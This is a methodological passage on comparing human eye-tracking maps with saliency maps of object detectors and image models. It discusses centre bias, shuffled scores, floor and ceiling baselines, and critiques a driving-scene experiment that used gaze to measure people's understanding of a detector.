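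Blur affects rank correlation as well as the intersection. Christian and colleagues blurred their models' maps by various amounts and kept the best width for each model. This raised every model's rank correlation with gaze by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the human ceiling, without changing the models themselves. Researchers should therefore choose the blur width before they see the scores. Reporting a correlation with a shuffled AUC is probably most informative, since the correlation is sensitive to extra areas and the shuffled AUC discounts people's habit of looking at the middle.

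### Similarity to gaze and faithfulness to the model

None of these scores measures faithfulness, but they could be a convenient substitute if saliency maps that looked more like gaze were also more faithful. The weak link with insertion that Liu and colleagues found, and the missing one with deletion, count against this. They calculated each correlation across images of driving scenes, using Pearson correlation with gaze as the measure of similarity. Higher scores meant more faithful maps on both tests:

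| Detector | Similarity and insertion | Similarity and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.09 (p = 0.023) | −0.04 (p = 0.275) |
| YOLOv5s | 0.18 (p < 0.001) | −0.03 (p = 0.525) |

These numbers would be close to 1 if similarity were a good substitute for faithfulness. Even at the largest value, similarity accounted for about 3% of the variation in insertion scores. The significance levels fit a sample of about 640, which would be 320 images with two closely related saliency methods applied to each. Two maps of the same image aren't independent, so the evidence for the value of 0.09 is weaker than its p-value suggests. Fragmented saliency maps may have distorted the deletion scores for Faster R-CNN, but that doesn't explain why there was no relation for YOLOv5s.

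These correlations only compare images within one family of saliency methods, and a wider range of methods might show a stronger link. But the same researchers also trained saliency maps to look more like gaze, and those results count against a general link too. The trained maps' correlation with gaze was above 0.7 for both detectors and classifiers, if the gaze for classifiers came from the explanation task. Their faithfulness mostly rose for detectors but fell slightly for classifiers.

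Akter and colleagues found a similar separation using tumour outlines drawn by radiologists instead of gaze. They trained a network to classify brain tumours on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and trained another version to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image was flipped or cropped. In the second version, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour 36% of the time, up from 27%. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion got worse, from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the score on a third test, which removed whole regions, stayed at 0.57. Anyone who looked only at the overlap with tumours would have reported a clear improvement in the explanations. However, the extra training may have changed what the network relied on as well as its maps, and the researchers used only one random seed.

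A poor match with gaze doesn't show that a model's evidence is bad. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered a question about a sports picture, but its saliency map highlighted the surface and lines of the court, while people had looked at the players. If the saliency map is right, a user who understood the model would know that the lines mattered, but looking at them would lower her score if her gaze were compared with other people's.

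### Five radiologists and a classifier of chest X-rays

Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, show how much the choice of score can matter with expert viewers. They used eye-tracking data from five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays while dictating reports. They weighted fixations by duration and blurred them by 1°. The models were convolutional networks trained to recognise 14 labels, such as particular abnormalities. Some models had attention gates, learned masks that strengthen some parts of the feature maps and weaken others, and the rest did not.

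Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each label, while a radiologist's gaze covers the whole examination. The researchers therefore combined the 14 maps in three ways: using only the labels the network judged present, weighting each label by its probability, and counting all labels equally. They compared each combined map with the average gaze of four radiologists at a time. They made the same comparison for the remaining radiologist's gaze, to see how well experts agree, and for a plain outline of the lung area.

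They calculated correlation and AUC, then a shuffled version of each. Their shuffled correlation subtracts the saliency map's correlation with the average gaze on all the X-rays, so zero means that the map resembles this picture's gaze no more than it resembles gaze on X-rays in general. The table shows Grad-CAM with all labels counted equally:

| Map compared with gaze | Correlation | AUC | Shuffled correlation | Shuffled AUC |
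|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.790 | 0.028 | 0.558 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | 0.735 | −0.187 | about 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM, no gates | 0.437 | 0.696 | −0.067 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, with gates | 0.343 | 0.678 | 0.029 | 0.529 |

On plain correlation, the lung outline matched a radiologist's gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze did, although the outline contained no information about disease. Chest X-rays have similar layouts, and radiologists look at the lungs in every one. The shuffled scores removed most of this advantage and changed the ranking of the networks. The network without gates matched gaze better on both plain scores, but the network with gates matched it better on both shuffled scores.

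Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, after correction for this habit, saliency maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is. The shuffled correlation supports this, at 0.029 against 0.028. But both values are barely above zero on a scale from −2 to 2, so their similarity mostly reflects how little the radiologists agreed with each other once the common pattern was removed. On shuffled AUC, the other radiologist scored clearly higher. The shuffled correlations were somewhat higher on the 74 X-rays that most of the radiologists considered abnormal, at 0.045 for Grad-CAM and 0.048 for the radiologists, and both were slightly negative on the 17 normal ones.

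The match also depended on how the labels were combined. For the network without gates, the plain correlation was 0.252 when the map included only the labels the network judged present, and 0.437 when it included all 14. The researchers suggest that this is because radiologists have to check for every abnormality, including those the patient doesn't have. After the correction, including all the labels improved the match only for the network with gates. The researchers didn't run deletion or insertion tests, so the study can't show whether either network relied on the places its map marked.

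## Choosing comparison maps that give a score meaning

In the chest X-ray study, an outline of the lungs with no information about disease correlated at 0.637 with radiologists' gaze, so a saliency map with the same correlation would not have been impressive. Deletion scores have the same problem. The gaze map in the van example scored 0.54, but that number alone doesn't show whether the viewers picked out the important parts of the van or almost any map would have done as well. To interpret it, a researcher needs a floor, which is the score of a map that takes no understanding of the model to produce, and a ceiling, which is the score of the best map she could reasonably expect.

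### Maps for the floor and the ceiling

A random map gives the lowest baseline. For a deletion test, it should be made of randomly placed spots with the same blur as the gaze map, so that both maps leave solid holes in the image rather than scattered ones.

A centre map shows where people look on other images, so it captures their general viewing habits but nothing about the picture being tested. A map of object outlines marks every vehicle in the picture. It needs blurring, because otherwise all the pixels inside the outlines have the same value and the map doesn't rank them for deletion. The last map that sets a minimum score comes from naive viewers who do the same task as the people under study.

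| Floor | What a gaze map needs in order to beat it |
|---|---|
| Random map | Some information about where the model's evidence is |
| Centre map | Information about this particular picture |
| Object outlines | Information about which objects, or which parts of them, matter most |
| Naive viewers | Something people don't already bring to the task |

The naive viewers matter most here, because only they show how well people do before they have learned anything about the model.

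The usual ceiling for similarity scores is how well people's gaze matches other people's gaze, since nobody expects a saliency map to match it better. For faithfulness, the usual choice is the best available saliency map, though a gaze map can score higher because this isn't a true maximum. In the van example, a researcher could find the best possible order by running the detector on all 32 combinations of the five regions. With 100 regions there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, so she has to use the best map she has. She should choose the saliency method on other images, so that she doesn't pick one that scored best by chance, and blur its maps as much as the gaze maps.

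### The habit of looking at the middle

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) gives two main reasons for centre bias: photographers tend to put interesting things in the middle, and viewers tend to look there first. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) adds the initial position of the eyes in their sockets and a bias in how the eyes move.

The effect on scores is large. Bylinskii and colleagues calculated scores for several simple maps on their benchmark of 300 photographs, which 39 people had viewed freely for two seconds each:

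| Map compared with gaze | Intersection | Correlation | Normalised scanpath saliency | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many viewers (estimate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| One viewer | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Centre map | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gaze on another picture | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Blank map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

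The centre map scored higher than a real viewer on intersection. Its AUC was within 0.02 of a real viewer's, and even infinitely many viewers would reach an AUC of only 0.92. Someone who saw an AUC of 0.78 without the rest of the table would probably think it was good.

How strongly people favour the centre of a picture depends on the task. Zhang measured how far fixations fell from the centre on pictures without the search target. Both searchers and free viewers favoured the middle, but searchers looked somewhat farther out. A centre map from free viewing would therefore be too concentrated for a study in which people search for vehicles, and its score could be too low or too high. The researcher should build the centre map from gaze in her own task.

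Correcting for the centre can also go too far. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* argues that shuffled AUC can penalise correct predictions because it takes comparison points from other pictures without considering how close they are to the real fixations. Suppose the car ahead is in the middle of a driving scene and everyone looks at it. Many of the comparison points will land on the same car, so marking it will add little to a saliency map's score, even if the detector depends on it. A model may also rely more on the middle of the picture, as *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* suggests models that match pictures with text might. A centre map would then partly reflect what the model uses. It is therefore best to report the score both with and without the correction.

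### A centre map at 94% of the human ceiling

The June 2026 study by Christian and colleagues shows how much these comparisons can change how a result is interpreted. They showed 200 photographs, each containing at least one person, to 49 students. In the "describe" task, 22 students said what was in the scene. In the "social" task, the other 27 picked a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

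The researchers trained four captioning models on the same data. Each had an encoder, which turns the picture into features, and a decoder, which writes the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and the decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running memory from word to word. They calculated the rank correlation between each model's attention map and each participant's gaze map, and averaged the results. As the human ceiling, they used the average correlation between two participants' gaze maps, which was 0.248 for the description task and 0.272 for the social task.

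They scored several simpler maps the same way. The centre map averaged people's gaze on the other 199 photographs. The person outlines and face markings came from annotations supplied with the photographs. GBVS, an older, hand-designed method, marks places that stand out from the rest of the picture. Molmo and Qwen3.5 are large ready-made models.

The researchers then removed the influence of the centre map with a partial correlation, which measures how far two maps still agree after allowing for what each shares with a third:

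$$r_{MG\cdot C}=\frac{r_{MG}-r_{MC}\,r_{GC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MC}^2)(1-r_{GC}^2)}}$$

Here $M$ is the model's map, $G$ the gaze map and $C$ the centre map. In the describe task, the convolutional model with an LSTM correlated with gaze at 0.222, and the centre map correlated with gaze at 0.233. Averaged over both tasks, the model's map correlated with the centre map at 0.55. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.12. Christian and colleagues calculated it separately for each participant and picture and got 0.109. The agreement between participants also fell, from 0.248 to 0.203, because they shared a tendency to look at the middle. The model's corrected score is therefore 54% of the ceiling, down from 89%.

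The table gives all scores as percentages of the human ceiling:

| Map | Describe, raw | Describe, centre removed | Social, raw | Social, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional + LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| Convolutional + transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| Vision transformer + LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| Vision transformer + transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Molmo | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
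| Qwen3.5 | 66 | 32 | 76 | 54 |
| GBVS | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Centre map | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
| Person outlines | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |
| Face markings | 79 | 54 | 87 | 67 |

The centre map and Molmo both scored 94% when people described scenes. After the correction, Molmo kept nearly all of its score, while the centre map's score fell to zero. GBVS also lost most of its score, and its maps were almost the same as the centre map, with a correlation of 0.93.

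The correction also weakens one of the study's conclusions. On the raw scores, convolutional encoders beat vision transformers with either decoder and in both tasks. With the centre removed, their lead in the social task shrank to two percentage points, and in the describe task with an LSTM decoder they fell behind, at 54% against 63%. They kept a clear advantage only in the describe task with a transformer decoder. Much of their original lead seems to have come from a tendency to mark the centre. The advantage of LSTM decoders over transformer decoders was less affected, although one of the four comparisons was no longer significant.

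Removing the centre made little difference to the person outlines. In the social task they reached 98% of the ceiling before the correction and 92% after it, more than any of the models. Participants had to choose a person and work out what that person was attending to, so they looked at people. A map that marks everyone in the picture will match their gaze well, whatever else it leaves out. The equivalent in a driving study is an outline of every vehicle. A gaze map that does no better than this outline is not evidence that the viewers distinguished one vehicle from another.

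### A low ceiling makes every map look good

The ceiling was low because it came from comparing one participant with another, and individual gaze maps are noisy. The centre map has far less noise because it averages the gaze of many people on many pictures. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a centre map captures 94% of what can be predicted about people's gaze.

A stricter ceiling would compare each participant with the average of all the others. If two participants correlate at $r$ on average, one participant should correlate with the average of $k$ others at about

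$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

The formula gives 0.47 for the describe task, with $r$ at 0.248 and 21 others. The centre map's 0.233 would be about 50% of that ceiling instead of 94%. In the social task, the stricter ceiling would be about 0.50, and the person outlines would fall from 98% to 54% of the ceiling. These are rough estimates because the formula treats rank correlations like ordinary ones. Christian and colleagues used a group ceiling for five additional similarity scores, comparing the average gaze of one half of the participants with that of the other half.

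Both ceilings are correct, but they suit different questions. The lower one is right for testing whether a map predicts one person's gaze as well as another person's gaze does, and the higher one is right for measuring how much of the predictable pattern the map captures. A percentage of "the human ceiling" is hard to interpret unless the paper states which ceiling it used.

### Naive viewers can explain a detector

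The floors so far are artificial maps, which need no extra participants. But people already know a lot about cars before they see a detector's output. Liu and colleagues tested the extent of that knowledge, though their aim was to improve saliency maps.

Forty-nine people searched for vehicles in 160 driving scenes, and 27 people searched in another 160. None of them knew anything about the two detectors, YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had trained on 69,400 driving images. The researchers used deletion and insertion to compare the pooled gaze maps with saliency maps from four gradient-based methods.

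On insertion, the gaze maps were more faithful than the saliency maps in most cases. On deletion, they were more faithful for YOLOv5s but not for Faster R-CNN, whose saliency maps were fragmented. So people who had never seen the detectors at work usually produced better maps of what the detectors relied on than methods with access to the detectors' internal calculations.

In the shorter conference paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Human Attention-Guided Explainable AI for Object Detection*, deleting a small part of the picture hurt the YOLOv5s detector more when the deletion followed the FullGrad-CAM map than when it followed the gaze map. Once more of the picture was gone, following the gaze map did more damage. The researchers take this as a sign that FullGrad-CAM finds some specific key features but misses others. The early part of the deletion curve may be more useful for a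 study of understanding, because the naive viewers still had room to improve there, which a score for the whole curve could hide.

Image classifiers gave the opposite result. The researchers used two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, and 144 pictures from the earlier naming and explanation tasks. Gaze maps from both tasks were less faithful than the saliency maps, although those from the explanation task were more faithful than those from the naming task.

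Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors use similar features, while people and classifiers differ more. This may be true, but the 2023 comparison doesn't establish it. A person searching for vehicles looks at vehicles, and deleting vehicles is bound to lower a vehicle detector's confidence. Without a map of vehicle outlines for comparison, we can't tell whether the gaze maps scored well because people looked at the right parts of each vehicle or merely because they looked at vehicles. The detectors' saliency maps were also a low standard for comparison. In one of the paper's analyses, a basic map for YOLOv5s had an insertion score of only 0.010.

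### Training saliency maps to resemble gaze

If naive gaze is a better guide to a detector than the usual saliency maps, then making saliency maps more like gaze should improve them. Liu and colleagues built a method with eight adjustable numbers. Four control how strongly the positive and negative values in the network's feature maps and gradients count, and four control the strength and width of two blurs. The researchers adjusted these numbers to make the saliency maps as similar as possible to the gaze maps from the first 160 scenes, then tested the method on the second set.

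For detectors, the new maps were closer to gaze and more faithful than the existing ones, except on the deletion score for Faster R-CNN. In the conference paper, which covered only YOLOv5s, they were also more faithful than the human gaze maps. The settings transferred to everyday photographs too, but with modest gains over ordinary Grad-CAM of 0.015 on deletion and 0.024 on insertion.

For classifiers, the new maps resembled gaze more closely but were slightly less faithful on every measure except insertion for Xception. In the 2024 journal version of the study, Liu and colleagues report that users nevertheless trusted the new maps more for both kinds of model.

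The detector results look like evidence that human gaze contains information about which features a detector uses. But the researchers also tested parts of the method separately, and those results suggest a simpler explanation. Higher is better in every column:

| Detector | Version of the method | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | None of the new parts | 0.448 | 0.010 | 0.355 |
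| YOLOv5s | Blurs only | 0.561 | 0.081 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv5s | Full method | 0.566 | 0.084 | 0.691 |
| Faster R-CNN | None of the new parts | 0.776 | 0.056 | 0.535 |
| Faster R-CNN | Blurs only | 0.669 | 0.132 | 0.640 |
| Faster R-CNN | Full method | 0.670 | 0.129 | 0.720 |

For YOLOv5s, the blurs alone produced about 95% of the improvement on both tests. For Faster R-CNN, they did slightly better on insertion than the full method. The researchers had tuned the blurs to match gaze, but a blur only spreads what the saliency map already marked over the surrounding area, without using any information about object parts such as wheels or windscreens. Some of the naive viewers' advantage over the original saliency maps may also come from blurring, since the researchers had blurred every fixation.

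A gaze-trained map can serve as the ceiling for faithfulness because the deletion test measures the map's effect on the detector. But using it as the standard for a similarity score would be circular.

Despite these reservations, the comparison with naive viewers shows that a gaze map can be highly faithful to a detector even when nobody who contributed to it knows anything about the detector. If a researcher recorded only trained users and found that their gaze explained YOLOv5s better than a saliency map did, she might credit the training, although untrained viewers' gaze would have done the same. Gaze may be more informative with classifiers, where naive viewers' gaze maps score further below the saliency maps and the viewers have more to learn.

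### The distance from floor to ceiling

A researcher can combine the floor and the ceiling into an index:

$$I=\frac{S-F}{C-F}$$

Here $S$ is the score of the gaze map, $F$ the floor and $C$ the ceiling. The index is 0% for a map that scores at the floor and 100% for one that scores at the ceiling. It can fall outside that range.

Research on predicting gaze already uses a similar measure. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) compares a model's information gain over a centre map with the largest gain possible, which it estimates by predicting each viewer's fixations from those of all the other viewers. If the centre map gives the place where someone looked a probability of 0.01 and the model gives it 0.04, the model gains two bits for that fixation, because it doubled the probability twice. By this measure, *Deep Gaze I* (2014) found that the best existing model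 captured 34% of the possible gain. *DeepGaze II* (2016) reached 87%.

In the van example, the gaze map scored 0.54 on deletion and the saliency map 0.616. If a centre map scored 0.40, the index would be (0.54 − 0.40) / (0.616 − 0.40) = 0.14 / 0.216, or about 65%.

The viewers' gaze ranked the regions of the van by their effect on the detector much better than a general habit of looking at the middle would have, and it came about two thirds of the way to the saliency map. This doesn't mean that the viewers knew 65% of the features the detector uses, or that they knew any of them. They may have looked at the windscreen and wheels because people use those parts to recognise a van, without thinking about the detector.

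Changing the floor changes the index, even when the gaze map and the saliency map stay the same. If naive viewers' gaze also scores 0.54, the index above that floor is zero. If the naive viewers score 0.52, the index is 0.02 / 0.096, or 21%. If they score 0.56, it is −36%. The 65% and the 21% would both correctly describe the same gaze map, but only the 21% excludes the agreement that naive viewers also show.

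A higher floor also makes the index less stable. With the centre map as the floor, an error of 0.02 in the gaze map's score changes the index by 9 percentage points. With naive viewers at 0.52, the same error changes it by 21 points, which is as large as the whole effect. When a picture's floor and ceiling are almost equal, the index can be absurd. For example, if a second picture has a floor of 0.50, a gaze score of 0.46 and a ceiling of 0.51, its index is −400%. Averaging that with the 65% from the van gives −168%. It is better to average the scores first and then calculate one index, which gives 44%. The researcher should also report the raw scores and a confidence interval.

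The naive viewers have to match the people under study in everything except what they know about the model. They need the same instruction, since Zhang and colleagues found that the later layers of YOLOv5s matched gaze nearly twice as well when people searched as when they viewed passively. They also need the same pictures, since Liu and colleagues' gaze-trained saliency maps for YOLOv5s correlated with gaze at 0.71 in scenes with problems such as darkness, blur or glare, and at 0.65 in clear ones. Each map should pool the same number of viewers, because a map from 49 people has less noise than one from 17 and may score higher for that reason alone.

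With all of this matched, a score clearly above the naive floor would show that the informed viewers looked more at the places that affect the detector. They might have understood the detector better, or the explanations might have drawn their attention to those places without changing what they expected it to do. To distinguish these, the researcher also needs the viewers' predictions of what the detector will do. A score at the naive floor is also ambiguous. The viewers may have learned nothing, or they may have learned when the detector fails while still looking at the same parts of the same vehicles, if they began by assuming that it judges pictures as they do.

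## The driving-scene experiment that used gaze as a measure of understanding

To find out whether a gaze score changes with understanding, a researcher has to record people's gaze and test their predictions before and after they learn about a model. Qi and colleagues did this with a vehicle detector. They expected training to improve people's predictions and draw their gaze towards the features the detector uses, especially if the training included saliency maps.

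### Photographs, tasks and training

Qi and colleagues recruited 68 people aged 18 to 30 from a local university. They used YOLOv5s as the detector and selected three sets of 32 photographs from CODA, a collection of driving scenes chosen for their unusual objects. In each set, about half the objects were hits, a quarter were misses and a quarter were false alarms. The detector therefore found about two thirds of the vehicles, and about two thirds of its detections were correct. Anyone who assumed that it detects what a person would see would often be wrong.

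Each participant went through five stages:

1. **Detection.** Participants clicked on every car, bus and truck in the photographs from all three sets.
2. **Forward simulation.** They saw one set again, now with a box around every real vehicle. They clicked on the vehicles they expected the detector to find, and on anything else they expected it to mistake for a vehicle.
3. **Counterfactual simulation.** They saw a photograph with one of the detector's hits marked, then a copy in which a patch of coloured noise covered part of that vehicle. They judged whether the detector's output would change, and could switch between the two pictures as often as they liked.
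4. **Training.** They saw a second set with the detector's hits in green boxes, its misses in blue and its false alarms in red. One group, chosen at random, could also switch to a saliency map for each photograph.
5. **Both simulation tasks again**, with the remaining set. The order of the two test sets varied between participants, so a difference in difficulty between the sets couldn't pass for learning.

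Participants saw saliency maps only during training, so they had to apply whatever they learned to new photographs without the maps. The task was easier in other studies, such as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), where people could see explanations while predicting an AI's decisions.

### What people learned

The table gives the results for all participants together. Recall is the share of actual vehicles that a person or the detector finds, and precision is the share of their clicks or detections that mark actual vehicles. Partial η² is the share of the variation that training accounts for, after setting aside stable differences between people.

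| Level | Measure | After training | F(1, 66) | p | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Accuracy on counterfactual questions | Improved | 7.17 | .009 | .098 |
| Instance | Number of false alarms guessed | Rose | 29.35 | < .001 | .308 |
| Instance | Share of the detector's false alarms predicted | Improved | 14.59 | < .001 | .181 |
| Instance | Telling hits from misses | No detectable change | 1.38 | .244 | .020 |
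| System | Similarity of predicted recall to the participant's own | Fell | 6.87 | .011 | .094 |
| System | Similarity of predicted precision to the participant's own | Fell | 19.47 | < .001 | .228 |
| System | Similarity of predicted recall to the detector's | No detectable change | 0.61 | .439 | .009 |
| System | Similarity of predicted precision to the detector's | No detectable change | 0.86 | .375 | .013 |

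Qi and colleagues don't report average scores, so it isn't clear how many more questions people got right. Estimated from the test statistics, the average gain in counterfactual accuracy was about a third of the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a normal distribution, about 63% of people improved and the rest got worse.

The researchers conclude that seeing the detector's output was enough to improve feature-level understanding. But every participant had some form of training, so part of the gain might have come from taking the tests twice.

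The counterfactual score is also hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how often covering a patch, only a twentieth of the box around the vehicle, changed the detector's output. If it did so in 6 of 32 photographs, someone who always answered "no change" would be right 81% of the time without knowing which parts of a vehicle matter to the detector. During training, people saw how the detector handled intact photographs, but not photographs with part of a vehicle covered. They may have learned which features matter, or only gained a better idea of how easily the detector fails. A measure that separates correct "change" answers from a general tendency to answer "change" would help to distinguish these possibilities.

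The improvement on false alarms is similarly ambiguous. The researchers divided the number of false alarms each person predicted correctly by the number the detector actually made, so wrong guesses didn't lower the score. If the detector made 20 false alarms, a participant who predicted ten before training and got four right would score 20%. If she predicted twenty after training and got eight right, she would score 40%, even though still only four in ten of her guesses were right. The participants did guess many more false alarms after training, and that was the largest effect in the experiment. They had clearly learned that the detector reports vehicles that aren't there, but it is less certain that they had learned what it tends to mistake for a vehicle.

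For hits and misses, the researchers used a better measure, $d'$, which allows for a person's general optimism about the detector:

$$d'=z(H)-z(M)$$

Here $H$ is the share of the detector's hits that the participant clicked on, $M$ is the share of its misses that she clicked on, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who clicks on 80% of the hits and 60% of the misses has a $d'$ of about 0.59. If training makes her more doubtful, so that she clicks on 70% and 47%, her $d'$ is 0.60. She now expects more misses but is no better at saying which vehicles the detector will overlook, which is roughly what a null result on this measure means. In a car, overlooked vehicles are the detector mistakes that matter most.

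For the system level, Qi and colleagues listed the recall that a participant predicted for each photograph and compared the list with the detector's real recall, using cosine similarity. They did the same for precision, and they also compared each participant's predictions with her own performance in the detection task. The formula is

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i A_iB_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

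where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two values for photograph $i$. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the numbers, which makes it a poor measure of whether someone knows how well the detector performs. Suppose the detector's recall on four photographs is 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75. A participant who predicts exactly half of each value gets a perfect similarity of 1, although she thinks the detector is half as good as it is. A participant who predicts 0.75 for every photograph has the average exactly right and gets 0.95.

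The measure mostly reflects whether people know which photographs the detector handles well. The participants didn't get better at that, but they may still have learned that the detector finds about two vehicles in three. Their predictions became less like their own performance, so they had at least partly stopped assuming that the detector would perform as they did. Qi and colleagues suggest that this change of belief without a gain in accuracy reflects an illusion of understanding. That would mean people thought they understood the detector better than they did, but the researchers didn't ask them how well they thought they understood it.

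The saliency maps had no detectable effect on any of the eight measures in the table. The change after training did not differ significantly between the two groups, with p-values between .158 and .851. The researchers had calculated that 34 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference between the groups, and they had twice that number, so a large benefit is unlikely, but they could have missed a small one. There was little reason to expect any benefit for misses, because saliency maps of this kind usually mark only the evidence for objects that the detector has found.

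### Gaze became less predictable

The researchers used the hidden Markov models from the detection task to score how closely each person's gaze matched the explorative viewing style rather than the focused one.

These scores didn't change between the two forward simulation tests (p = .917), and during training they were almost the same with and without saliency maps (d = 0.02). Qi and colleagues infer that people attended to similar places in each case. That goes beyond the score, which measures how closely someone's viewing resembles one broad style rather than another. Two people who both scan along the horizon can get the same score even if one looks mainly at wheels and the other at windscreens.

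Entropy, the measure of how unpredictable a person's gaze is, rose in forward simulation after training (partial η² = .128, p = .003), by a similar amount in both groups. It didn't change in counterfactual simulation. During training, people who saw saliency maps had slightly lower entropy than those who didn't, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .053).

The researchers then tested whether the people whose entropy rose most had also learned most:

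| Change that went with a larger rise in entropy | β | p | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prediction of false alarms | .26 | .035 | 7% |
| More false alarms guessed | .22 | .072 | 5% |
| Predicted precision less like the participant's own | −.29 | .017 | 8% |
| Predicted precision less like the detector's | −.31 | .011 | 9% |
| Better accuracy on counterfactual questions | .20 | .095 | 4% |

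The first four rows concern entropy in forward simulation, and the last concerns counterfactual simulation. None of the five results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold from .05 to .01 for five tests. The results are also mixed. A larger rise in entropy was associated with better prediction of false alarms but less accurate beliefs about precision.

Qi and colleagues describe the less predictable gaze as a more adaptive strategy. A simpler explanation is that people were guessing more false alarms. They had to search outside the boxes for candidates, such as signs or barriers, and look at each one to click on it, which alone could make their gaze less predictable. The extra guesses would catch more of the detector's real false alarms, but they would also include false alarms in photographs where the detector had made none, making people's beliefs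 about its precision less accurate. If this explanation is right, entropy added little to what the clicks had already shown.

### The faithfulness of the gaze maps

The researchers made four gaze maps for each photograph and simulation task, one for each of the two groups before and after training. They scored the maps by deletion and compared the scores across photographs. Training made no significant difference to the scores in forward simulation (F(1, 59) = 1.12, p = .294) or counterfactual simulation (F(1, 59) = 0.66, p = .420). The effect of training also did not depend significantly on whether people had seen saliency maps (p = .113 and .238, respectively).

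These results don't rule out a modest change. The analysis covered 60 of the 64 test photographs. With 60 photographs, the forward simulation result corresponds to a change of about 0.14 standard deviations, and a 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.4. Qi and colleagues don't report whether the scores went up or down.

The design of the counterfactual task may have kept people's gaze the same. Everyone who judged a photograph saw the same randomly chosen noise patch and had to look at it to answer, both before and after training, so the gaze map would depend heavily on where the patch was.

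In forward simulation, the clearest change was in what people expected outside the boxes. Whether the deletion score could reflect this change depends on whether the researchers tracked false alarms as well as hits, which they don't specify. A participant who has learned that the detector mistakes a certain kind of barrier for a truck will spend time looking at barriers. If the researchers tracked only hits, her gaze map would score as less faithful because of something she correctly learned, since deleting a barrier doesn't change the detector's confidence in the real vehicles.

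### Did people already look at the right places?

Qi and colleagues also suggest that the scores stayed flat because people were looking at the features the detector uses from the start. In an exploratory analysis, they compared the overall gaze maps with the detector's saliency maps and found almost no difference in average faithfulness in either forward simulation (t(59) = 0.05, p = .960) or counterfactual simulation (t(55) = 0.07, p = .942). The two kinds of map also tended to score well on the same photographs, with correlations of .787 and .531. The researchers conclude that people could work out why the detector had succeeded or failed from their own knowledge of how to spot vehicles. If so, the saliency maps would have given them no new information.

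This account is plausible, and other experiments by the same group give it some support. Liu and colleagues found that the gaze of people who knew nothing about YOLOv5s was generally more faithful to the model than saliency maps from gradient-based methods the researchers had newly adapted for detectors. Zhang and colleagues found that the later layers of YOLOv5s resembled the gaze of people searching everyday photographs. The evidence from the driving-scene experiment itself is weaker than it looks.

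A non-significant difference doesn't show that two scores are equal. That requires an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, then tests whether the true difference is smaller than that in both directions. Qi and colleagues don't report such a test, but their numbers allow a rough one. In forward simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average difference between the two maps' scores runs from about −0.21 to 0.22 standard deviations of that difference, so a large average gap is unlikely. The researchers give no raw scores, so we don't know how much confidence a fifth of a standard deviation represents.

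Even equal scores wouldn't mean that the maps marked the same features. If a detector relies equally on a van's wheels and its windscreen, a map that ranks the wheels first and one that ranks the windscreen first can score the same. The researchers could have compared the maps directly by correlating the gaze map with the saliency map for each photograph, but they report only each map's faithfulness.

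The comparison also means little unless the saliency maps are good. Hsiao (2026), in *Comparability between AI and human cognition and its role in psychological research*, argues that researchers should confirm that a saliency map is faithful before comparing it with human data. Here, the saliency maps would need to clearly outperform a centre map or a map of vehicle outlines. The experiment has no such baseline, so the similar scores could just mean that noise disrupts YOLOv5s almost wherever it falls.

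The correlation of .787 seems more impressive, because it suggests that people and the saliency method succeeded and failed together. But some photographs give high deletion scores to any map. A detection that starts with a confidence of 0.9 has much further to fall than one that starts at 0.3. In this invented example, the score is the average drop in confidence during deletion:

| Photograph | Starting confidence | Average share lost, gaze map | Score, gaze map | Average share lost, random map | Score, random map |
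|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 60% | 0.54 | 45% | 0.41 |
| B | 0.70 | 70% | 0.49 | 35% | 0.25 |
| C | 0.50 | 60% | 0.30 | 45% | 0.23 |
| D | 0.30 | 70% | 0.21 | 35% | 0.11 |

Relative to the detector's starting confidence, the gaze map does better on exactly the photographs where the random map does worse. The two sets of scores still correlate at 0.88 because both depend on that starting confidence. Dividing each score by it would remove this cause of the correlation, but photographs also differ in how easily noise destroys their detections. For example, a car that the detector barely recognises may disappear as soon as anything nearby changes.

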